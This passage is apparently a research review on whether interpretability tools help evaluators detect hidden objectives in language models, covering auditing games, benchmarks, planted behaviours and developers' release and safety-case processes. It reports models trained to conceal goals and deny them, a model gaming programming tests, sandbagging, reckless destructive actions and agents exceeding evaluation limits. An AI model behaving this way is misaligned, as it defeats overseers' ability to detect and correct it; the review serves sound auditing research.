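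Larger networks made the problem worse. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but still left more than one interpretation.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not occur in language models. They think anyone who believes it doesn't should have to show why. They also ask whether we need a unique explanation. If we only want to predict and control a model, any explanation that lets us do so may be good enough.

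Makou and colleagues offer a partial answer from real language models. They gave five Pythia models sequences such as "A B C D … A B C", where the correct next word is "D", and varied how common the words were in the training data. An automated method found 75 circuits, and those for rare words looked different from those for common ones. Researchers could easily have concluded that the models handle rare words differently.

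But the circuits for rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The circuits seem to have differed because the search method had to choose between interchangeable connections. When the researchers tried their tests on small models trained to use two different rules, the tests did detect the difference.

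So two circuits that look different aren't necessarily rival explanations. This makes the large number of circuits in the XOR network less worrying, but it doesn't account for the different logical steps that fitted the same circuit. The finding also comes from simple tasks in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

An evaluator can accept several explanations if they all predict the same behaviour after release. If they don't, the evaluator has to test the model on cases where the predictions differ. This would be necessary if, for example, a model might be refusing requests either because they are dangerous or because they sound like a test.

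### Benchmarks for interpretability methods

Researchers can compare methods more fairly if everyone uses the same tasks and scores. MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, provides common scores and four tasks: completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models tested have up to 8 billion parameters, and some of the test data is private.

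One half of MIB is about finding circuits. It measures how much of the model's performance a circuit keeps when everything outside it takes activations from an altered prompt:

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here *m* is the model's score on the task, and "nothing" means that every part has been replaced. MIB repeats this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so that a method's result doesn't depend on one lucky size. The other half of MIB evaluates methods for finding where a model represents a named concept, by testing whether altering that place changes the answer as expected.

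A method trained on examples of the concept did best in the second half, while SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons. This agrees with the earlier finding that probes beat SAEs at detecting known concepts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition using MIB, methods that don't assume concepts are represented linearly brought substantial improvements.

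For most of MIB's models, however, nobody knows which connections the model really uses, so MIB can measure how well a circuit reproduces the behaviour but not whether it is the right circuit. The exception is one model that the researchers trained to complete the sentences using a circuit they chose.

*SAEBench* (2025) is the standard set of tests for SAEs. Most of its tests use concepts that people have labelled, such as a person's profession, and check how well the SAE's features match them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran six of the tests five times each on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The best test's scores varied by about 0.2% of their average. Another test removes the features for one concept and checks that other concepts survive, and its scores varied by 23% at one common setting.

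That test and a similar one had a worse flaw. At some settings, their scores fell as the SAE trained for longer, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both. He also trained four slightly different SAE designs three times each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs. A researcher who ran the others only once might choose a design that scored best by chance.

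Chanin checked whether the scores track real quality by using artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. The most reliable test was detecting labelled concepts across 113 datasets instead of the original five, so better benchmarks seem possible. But he couldn't check two of the six tests this way, because they need real language, which the artificial data doesn't contain. The artificial data also represents features as directions that add together, so an SAE could do well on it and still fail on a real concept that isn't represented that way.

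None of MIB's tasks involves deception, sandbagging or a hidden goal, and in all of them the researchers specify which behaviour or concept the method should explain. A good score therefore doesn't show that a method would help someone find out what is wrong with a model, which is what auditing games test.

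## Measuring what internal access adds to output testing

An internal method can give a correct result that is of no use to an evaluator. For example, if an SAE shows that a model favours one political party, but ten questions about politics would have shown the same bias, using the SAE only added work.

Researchers usually measure what an internal tool adds with auditing games like the UK AI Security Institute's search for sandbagging models. Uplift is the increase in the investigators' success when they have the tool:

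$$\text{uplift} = \text{success with the tool} - \text{success without it, for the same effort}$$

The condition about effort is easy to overlook. Suppose an investigator looks for 100 planted behaviours and finds 40 by questioning the models, then 52 when also using an internal tool. Using the tool takes extra time, and an investigator who spends that time on more questions instead finds 50. Internal access therefore accounts for only 2 of the 12 additional behaviours, and extra effort for the other 10.

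A difference of 2 in 100 could easily be chance, but methods with similar totals can still find different behaviours. If the tool found 12 behaviours that the extra questions missed, and missed 10 that they found, an investigator with time for both might find 62. It therefore helps to know which behaviours each method found, as well as how many.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published an influential auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the objective of getting high scores from its reward model, the automated system that scores answers during training, even where those scores were wrong.

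Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained. The model was first trained on text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

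*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of four teams with different access to a model found its hidden objective. This shows that people can uncover a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to measure how much access helps, since differences in skill or luck could matter as much as differences in access. The same people also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

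These successes also don't show that investigators need to read activations. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes on this task depended on access to the training data, and anyone who searches that data for "reward model" may find the invented paper. In a later study, Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same text as the model but failed with one whose training text left out the invented paper. The first SAE may therefore have served mainly as an indirect way to search the training data.

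### Comparing tools on 56 models

An AI investigator can play the same auditing game hundreds of times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to act as PRISM-4, a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on either chat transcripts that showed it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess to it. The milder method used only examples of answers that revealed nothing, while the stronger one also penalised confessions. Applying the four combinations of these methods to the 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

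The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model until it had written 25,000 tokens. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

Three of the tools only changed how the investigator questioned the model. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of replying as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first few words of the model's answer. Another tool provided transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that runs a standard set of test scenarios.

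| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigator's success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing the inputs | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three techniques added nothing when the investigator used them unaided, but they were the best tools in the study once a helper model generated many varied inputs for them.

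The five internal tools were SAEs, two kinds of steering, activation oracles and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The logit lens converts an activation from the middle of the model directly into a prediction of the next word. When the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the milder training against confession, the internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With transcripts and the milder training, they changed success by about one point. With the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 points for documents and 3.8 for transcripts.

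One planted behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, shows how much an SAE's apparent benefit depends on the baseline. On one version of the model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE had shown features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about specific policies. But prefilling and text completion, each with the helper model, both found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs, and an activation oracle found it in 14.

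The comparison's 25,000-token limit applied only to the investigator's own writing. It didn't count the helper model's extra prompts or the readings taken in advance with the SAE or the oracle. AuditBench can therefore show which tool helps this investigator most, but not which one achieves the most for a given amount of computing.

### Agents with natural-language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs, which describe activations in words, on the Haiku version of the Marks model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 various sets of tools and asked it to find the root cause of the Haiku model's odd behaviour. A report succeeded only if it established that the model had learned that its reward model's biases were a documented phenomenon. Noticing that the model kept adding chocolate to recipes was not enough.

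With only an NLA and ordinary conversation, the investigator could do this without seeing any training data. The researchers had not reliably observed this with earlier tools. The investigator would typically ask for a recipe, notice the chocolate, and find it described in the NLA's output as a known reward-model bias. An SAE that, like the NLA, was trained only on generic text did not reliably help, whichever other tools the investigator had. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

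The NLA raised the investigator's success rate when the investigator could search all of the training data. When the investigator could search only the early part, which contained the invented paper, searching worked so well that the NLA added nothing. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases the investigator found, so it was better at explaining strange behaviour than at finding more of it.

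This is some of the best evidence that evaluators can use an internal tool to answer a question they can't settle by talking to the model, but it comes from a single model. The result also depended on the choice of layer. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but never reward models. The researchers read the layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, and an evaluator of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that clue.

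The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. They did this because the old rules had undervalued reports that used such evidence, but the change favours their own tool.

### When the model explains itself

An investigator can sometimes learn what drives a model's decisions by asking it. If an experiment doesn't let investigators without an interpretability tool ask, the tool may get credit for information they could have obtained that way. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and presents a benchmark designed to control for it.

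They trained 720 small models based on Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. A model might, for example, say yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and a risk score is above 70. Each input had ten such fields, and the rule used one to four of them. A third of the models also learned to give the true reason for each decision, a third learned to give a false reason based on unrelated fields, and the rest did not learn to give reasons.

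Every investigator received the same ten inputs and the model's decisions on them. Some also received the model's explanation or one internal tool's output for those inputs. GPT-5.1 then guessed the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the guess to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of new decisions that the investigators predicted correctly.

| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanation learned | True explanation | False explanation |
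|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for an explanation worked best when it gave its true reasons, and was slightly harmful overall when it gave false ones. Gradients and a related method, relevance patching, estimate how much each field influenced the decision. Relevance patching improved on using the ten decisions alone by 3.7 to 6.4 points. The remaining internal tools gave no reliable benefit.

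Zhong and colleagues included another baseline that makes the gains look smaller. A simple program generated rules that fitted the ten decisions and let them vote on each new input. Without access to internals, it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three cases, almost matching relevance patching where the explanations were false. But the program was built with knowledge of the form the rules took, which an evaluator of a real model wouldn't have.

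They also proved a limit on what any tool can add. Let *D* be the decisions the investigator has seen, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision on it. For an investigator who makes the best possible use of everything, the gain in accuracy from the tool is at most:

$$\text{gain} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

*I* measures how much information *W* adds about *Y* beyond *D*, *V* and *X*. If *I* is 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), the gain can't exceed 10 percentage points. If the model's explanation already reveals the whole rule, *I* is zero and no tool can help, however accurate.

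The researchers then examined why gradient methods helped and the others didn't. For five of the fields in one scenario, they measured how much each tool's scores depended on whether the field was part of the rule, after controlling for the field's identity and value. Being part of the rule explained a further 55.5% of the variation in scores for relevance patching and 19% for gradients, but at most 2.3% for the SAE and logit-lens scores. Most of those scores reflected what the prompt contained, but the investigator needed to know which of its contents the model used.

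Relevance patching helped most when the investigator had few decisions to work from. With three decisions instead of ten, its advantage over using the decisions alone grew to about 10 points on models that gave false explanations or had learned none. It helped much less with complicated rules. When the rule used four fields and the model had learned no explanation, no investigator predicted more than about 61% of the decisions correctly, even though each field had a clear label.

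### Predicting what would change a behaviour

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested internal tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI agent read models' responses, mostly to prompts from real users, and picked out unexpected behaviours. It then edited the prompts to find out what caused the behaviours.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a piece of code. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it.

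Such experiments gave the researchers questions with known answers, for example whether renaming the parameters would change the error rate by at least 30 percentage points. They put 1,294 of these questions about Gemma to Claude Opus 4.8, which had to predict the answer from the conversation. In some runs it could also consult an internal tool up to five times. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same task. These are their AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

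| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the performance of any of the three models, and two made Gemini considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result when they tested behaviours of a second model, Qwen3 8B, and when they allowed Opus more tool calls.

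The tools influenced the predictions but didn't always improve them. With the NLA, Opus predicted more often that an edit wouldn't change the behaviour. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did change the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The NLA's descriptions often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they rarely stated that one caused the other, doing so for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

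The test also limited the tools to reading activations, because steering or activation patching would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. Karvonen and colleagues didn't try gradient methods, the only internal methods that helped in Pando. Nobody knows how far above 0.81 a perfect tool could score, since some edits may have unpredictable effects.

The task has no practical use in itself, because anyone who can query the model could make the edit and see what happens. The researchers treat it as a stand-in for questions that evaluators can't check this way, such as whether a model's unstated awareness that it was being tested caused a behaviour.

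Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether NLAs suggest explanations that people would otherwise miss. They took four case studies from the NLA paper, including one in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

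The list of guesses makes the Russian case weaker evidence of uplift than it first seems, although the guesses would still need checking and the NLA may have led its users to the right one sooner. To measure the uplift, researchers would have to compare investigators who use the NLA with investigators who ask a capable model for ideas and then check them.

### Why the results conflict

Investigators had a different task in each experiment. In AuditBench they had to discover what was odd about a model, in the NLA experiment to explain it, and in the last experiment to predict the effect of a particular edit. A tool could easily help with one task and not the others, but there are also more specific reasons why the results disagree.

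The measured uplift from internal access depends partly on the quality of the questioning in the output tests. The same sparse autoencoder (SAE) result on AI regulation counts as a success when compared with ordinary chat but a failure when compared with a well-designed prompting tool. Researchers who put less work into their output tests than into their internal tools will therefore tend to report too much uplift. Putting more work into the output tests can likewise lead them to report too little, and the best output tools in AuditBench had a helper model to make them effective.

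Another factor is how openly the model shows or explains its behaviour. Some of the AuditBench models flattered users or promoted themselves in ordinary conversation, and the investigator reliably noticed this by chatting, so no tool could add much. In Pando, the model's own explanation was the best source of information when it was true and a poor one when it was false. Evaluators worry most about models that hide their reasons, so they should give the most weight to results from models that explain nothing or mislead.

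The investigator also has to be able to use the tool. One AuditBench model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The SAE revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It also affected output tools. The investigator never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

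A tool can also do harm by taking up the investigator's attention. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and investigators spent their time on these false leads. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those who had only chat.

More capable investigators may close some of this gap, but they would probably also get better at questioning. Pando provides some evidence that using existing tools better brings only limited gains. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve their investigator. The best one was only 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate at predicting decisions than relevance patching.

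The remaining reason is how researchers plant the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, success in AuditBench was 51.3% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, and 22.2% on models trained on transcripts and given the stronger version. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

The main doubt about auditing games is that planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident. There is good evidence that some are unusually easy to find from the inside. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 models containing planted behaviours with the originals from before that training. They ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first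 five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\,\text{after}} - h_j^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

The texts were unrelated to the planted behaviours, but the differences still revealed them. One model had learned false facts about baking. When the researchers steered it along the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to describe how to bake cakes.

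An investigator based on GPT-5 received these results and could put five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified at least the general subject or nature of the training in 91% of cases. An investigator without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

But the method found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. Minder and colleagues suspect that a planted behaviour leaves a clear trace because its training examples all share a subject, which the model learns to represent all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the trace, but sometimes also weakened the false beliefs the researchers were trying to plant. If natural behaviours come from broad training, uplift measured on narrowly trained models will be too high.

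In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) checked whether the training method still matters when models show the same behaviour equally often. They trained 61 models of about 1 billion parameters to believe false facts about baking, prefer Italian food or bring up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one until models with the same behaviour showed it at similar rates.

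The internal tools still found the behaviour much more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers used the most realistic method, which worked the behaviour into the model's original post-training instead of adding it afterwards. It was also harder to find in models that had learned it from another model's answers. Activation oracles revealed it 16.3% of the time in those models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly.

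Mixing in unrelated data to make the models more realistic did not consistently have this effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour substantially harder to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four. This contradicts the simple advice to add more unrelated data. The ranking of the training methods also changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. The models were very small and their behaviours harmless, so the percentages probably won't carry over to frontier models, but the warning against relying on a single training method seems more likely to hold.

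Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones, particularly from outputs, because researchers often train their models not to confess to them. A bad behaviour that arises by accident may be easy to see. This difference could also exaggerate the uplift from internal access, because it makes the task harder for an investigator who has only outputs. In AuditBench, however, the stronger training against confession also made the internal tools less helpful, so concealment doesn't always give them an advantage.

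Karvonen and colleagues give a plausible reason why their natural behaviours were so different. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation, and that concept is probably the secret. In the random-number example, the cause was the words "max" and "min", which were in the prompt. Nothing in the activations would look out of place, so the investigator had to work out which of many ordinary details had misled the model.

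Their experiment is the most direct evidence here that uplift can disappear on natural behaviours. But the behaviours were mostly ordinary mistakes and quirks, and the researchers selected ones that a change to the prompt could explain. None of these experiments included a hidden goal that arose by accident. Such a goal might be active in many unrelated conversations, as planted ones often are, and then an internal tool might find it.

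## From a result to a release decision or a standard test

Suppose an evaluator uses an interpretability method to search a model for hidden goals and finds none. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a hidden goal was before the search, how often the method detects hidden goals that exist, and how often it raises false alarms.

### Reading a clean result

As an illustration, suppose that 10% of models like this one have a hidden goal, and that the method finds 70% of those goals but also raises an alarm on 5% of the models that have none. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden goal, and the method misses 30 of them. It gives a clean result to 855 of the other 900. So 885 models get a clean result, and 30 of those, about 3.4%, have a hidden goal.

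In general, if *p* is the chance of a hidden goal before the search, *d* is the share of hidden goals the method finds and *f* is its false alarm rate, then:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The search has cut the chance by about two-thirds. But the 70% figure probably comes from trials on planted goals, and goals that arise by accident may be harder to find. If the method finds only 30% of those, it misses 70 of the 100, and the chance after a clean result is 70/925, or about 7.6%, so the evaluator has learned very little.

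| Share of hidden goals the method finds | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean result | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 70% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the method flags models with and without hidden goals equally often, so its results carry no information. In the 30% row, a clean result barely changes the estimate, but an alarm raises it from 10% to 40%. A method can therefore justify further work on a model even when it is far too weak to clear one.

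The starting figure of 10% is even harder to defend than the detection rate. It is a judgement, because nobody has a collection of frontier models in which the share with hidden goals is known. If a model passes the test that finds 70% of hidden goals, the remaining chance that it has one is 0.3% with a starting chance of 1%, and 12% with a starting chance of 30%. An evaluator should report the starting figure separately from the test result, so that readers who disagree can substitute their own.

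A second method helps if it misses different goals from the first. If two methods each find 70% of goals and their errors are independent, two clean results lower the chance that the model has such a goal from 10% to about 1.1%. If the second method always gives the same result as the first, the chance stays at 3.4%, the same as after one clean result. Two tools that read the same layer of the same model could easily miss the same goals, so evaluators should check how often both miss the same planted goals before counting their results as separate evidence.

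Even a well-supported 3.4% doesn't settle whether to release the model. It might be acceptable for a model that drafts emails but much too high for one that can change a company's training code without review. Someone has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable for each use.

### How internal findings have counted at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most about how it reaches such decisions. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its verdict on misalignment with a chain of eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour broadly.

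Four further claims support this one, and they fit the calculation above quite well. Three concern how likely the problem was to begin with, based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, and the particular training these models received. The fourth is that the results of the alignment assessment make such misalignment unlikely. Findings from a model's internals bear mostly on this fourth claim, as does a great deal of output testing. Other claims in the chain concern how much harm the safeguards would prevent if the model were misaligned. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on internal evidence alone, and a weak internal result would damage it less than one might expect.

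The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, has a separate section on internal methods but puts only behavioural evidence under the heading "primary". Anthropic placed its experiments on suppressing evaluation awareness in a part about how reliable the assessment is. Used this way, an internal method mainly helps evaluators decide how far to trust the output tests.

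The same system card reports a finding about the model's internals that might have counted against it. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to do what a user had asked, and Anthropic's interpretability work indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while it took them. That seems worse than carelessness, since a model that doesn't recognise a rule could perhaps be taught it, while this one apparently recognised the rule and broke it anyway. Anthropic still assessed the overall risk from misalignment as very low. This is defensible if the actions were limited and visible, because the assessment concerned catastrophic harm. Even so, the finding helped describe the model but did not change the conclusion about risk.

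In September, Anthropic did change its conclusion, assessing the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It cited recently disclosed incidents in which its models had acted outside the intended limits of cybersecurity evaluations. Researchers had studied model internals for years but had not anticipated this behaviour, at least not publicly.

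The verdict for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, was still low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presented the model as the company's best so far on alignment, based on the automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Outside evaluators, including METR, also tested the model before release.

In November the company released Claude Mythos 5.2, again with a verdict of low. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, tentatively agreed with that verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but complained that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes". He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up a little, and then it decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions.

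One of his examples shows the difficulty, although it isn't about interpretability. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automating research, and Mowshowitz strongly disagreed. METR's range runs from just below a doubling to well above it, so people can read it either way unless they have agreed beforehand how to treat the uncertainty. Evaluators would have the same argument about an internal test that found "between 35% and 93%" of hidden goals.

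Interpretability findings have had clearer effects on work before the release decision than on the decision itself. They guided Anthropic's investigation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, pointed to the faulty training examples that caused Opus 4.6 to reply in Russian, and led to some fixes while Mythos Preview was in training. But when suppressing test awareness made Claude Opus 4.7 somewhat more deceptive, Anthropic released the model anyway. There seems to be no published case in which an interpretability finding was enough by itself to stop a release.

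### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI uses activations mainly for continuous monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If a serious violation looks likely, the case goes to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

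This lets internal readings start a process that can stop a training run. It also suits a probe, because investigators examine the model's actions before anyone decides what happened. A release decision is much more demanding because there may be no actions to examine.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) emphasises outputs when discussing whether a model can be monitored well enough. It defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI evaluates this during training and before deployment. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

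OpenAI's system cards give outsiders less information than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called that model's card thin and doubted that its tests would have picked up a new alignment problem. The public evidence about Google is thinner still. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro often named a test and said the company had learned a lot from it, but left out the results. He is one commentator writing about particular models, but if a company withholds results, outsiders can't tell how much weight it gave to any kind of evidence. Google DeepMind's researchers have published some of the most useful criticism of SAEs and deception probes, which suggests that the company takes the methods' limits seriously but doesn't show what role the methods play in its releases.

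### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a more disciplined way to turn evidence into a decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people, and the UK's AI Security Institute has promoted it for AI. *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues) argues that safety cases can help developers show decision-makers that a system is safe, but treats the methodology as an open research question.

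An internal finding can be one piece of evidence in a safety case. Suppose the evaluator estimates a 3.4% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a separate team estimates that the safeguards would fail to stop such a model 10% of the time. The chance of harm is then 0.034 × 0.1, or 0.34%. If the internal method is worse than expected and the chance of a hidden goal is really 7.6%, the chance of harm rises to 0.76%, though better safeguards could offset the increase.

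The multiplication is valid only if the second figure applies to models with a hidden goal. If the team measured the safeguards on honest models, or on a model that deliberately underperformed when trying to get around them, the true failure rate could be much higher. A written safety case at least makes this assumption visible, so someone can object to it.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for doing well on tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

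The proposal applies before the model is finished. Developers usually assess a model when they are about to release it, but a model can also do damage during training, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment.

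*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that under OpenAI's guidelines for safe AI training, the documentation should cover how training keeps the model aligned and how the company contains and monitors the model. After the training team writes its case, someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to reply. A group of senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then reviews the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims.

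Neither account of the guidelines names an internal method, though developers could use some to meet them. The Indian Express reports that, under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and should set thresholds that block a run. They could do that from the model's written reasoning alone, or add a probe or an NLA. OpenAI's activation classifiers could also support the part of the case about monitoring.

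The dissenting report may be the most valuable part of this process for interpretability. A team that makes a finding about a model's internals has an incentive to prefer one interpretation of it, and asking someone else to look for a competing one costs little compared with a training run. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, but a company can follow this process carefully and still have too little evidence for its conclusion.

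### Keeping the test out of training

Training a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable, because the model may learn to avoid triggering it while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect. Developers should therefore never reward or penalise a model for its score on a test of its internals that they will later use to judge it. Anthropic followed this rule with Mythos Preview's features. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines have a related rule, which says automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning during training, so that models don't learn to evade the people and systems that read it.

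A developer can also break the rule without meaning to. Suppose the test finds a hidden goal, and the developer adjusts the training and tries again, then releases the first version that passes. If every version has the goal and the test misses it 30% of the time, independently for each version, the chance that at least one of three versions passes is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The developer has then selected for a model whose hidden goal the test misses, even though no version was trained on the test's scores.

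Developers should be able to fix the problems they find, but they should use one set of internal tests during development and keep others back for the final assessment, ideally held by a different team. The final tests need to work differently enough from the earlier ones that they wouldn't automatically miss the same problems. Developers should also report how many versions they tested and what they changed after each alarm.

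Publishing the details of a test can make its results less reliable. A developer who knows exactly which planted goals an outside evaluator uses could, even with good intentions, end up training on very similar examples. The evaluator would then measure a detection rate that is too high, so some of the examples have to stay private.

### What a standard test would have to fix

A test is standard if different teams can run it on different models and get results that mean the same thing. The table lists what such a test would have to specify, using a search for hidden goals as the example.

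| What to fix | What the standard would specify | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The kinds of goal the search covers, and the exact version of the model | In individual studies, each with its own definition |
| Access | What evaluators may read and alter, and for how long | Partly, as proposed levels and private agreements |
| Reference models | Models with and without hidden goals, whose makers know the answers | Yes for planted goals, no for natural ones |
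| Thresholds | The score that counts as an alarm, and the error rates a method must achieve | Alarm scores for single probes, which often fail on new kinds of text |
| Error rates | Misses and false alarms on the reference models, with margins of error | For planted behaviours only |
| Controls | Random directions, honest models and strong output tests | Yes, but each team chooses its own |
| Repetition | A second team runs the test without seeing the first team's results | Occasionally, and mostly on open models |

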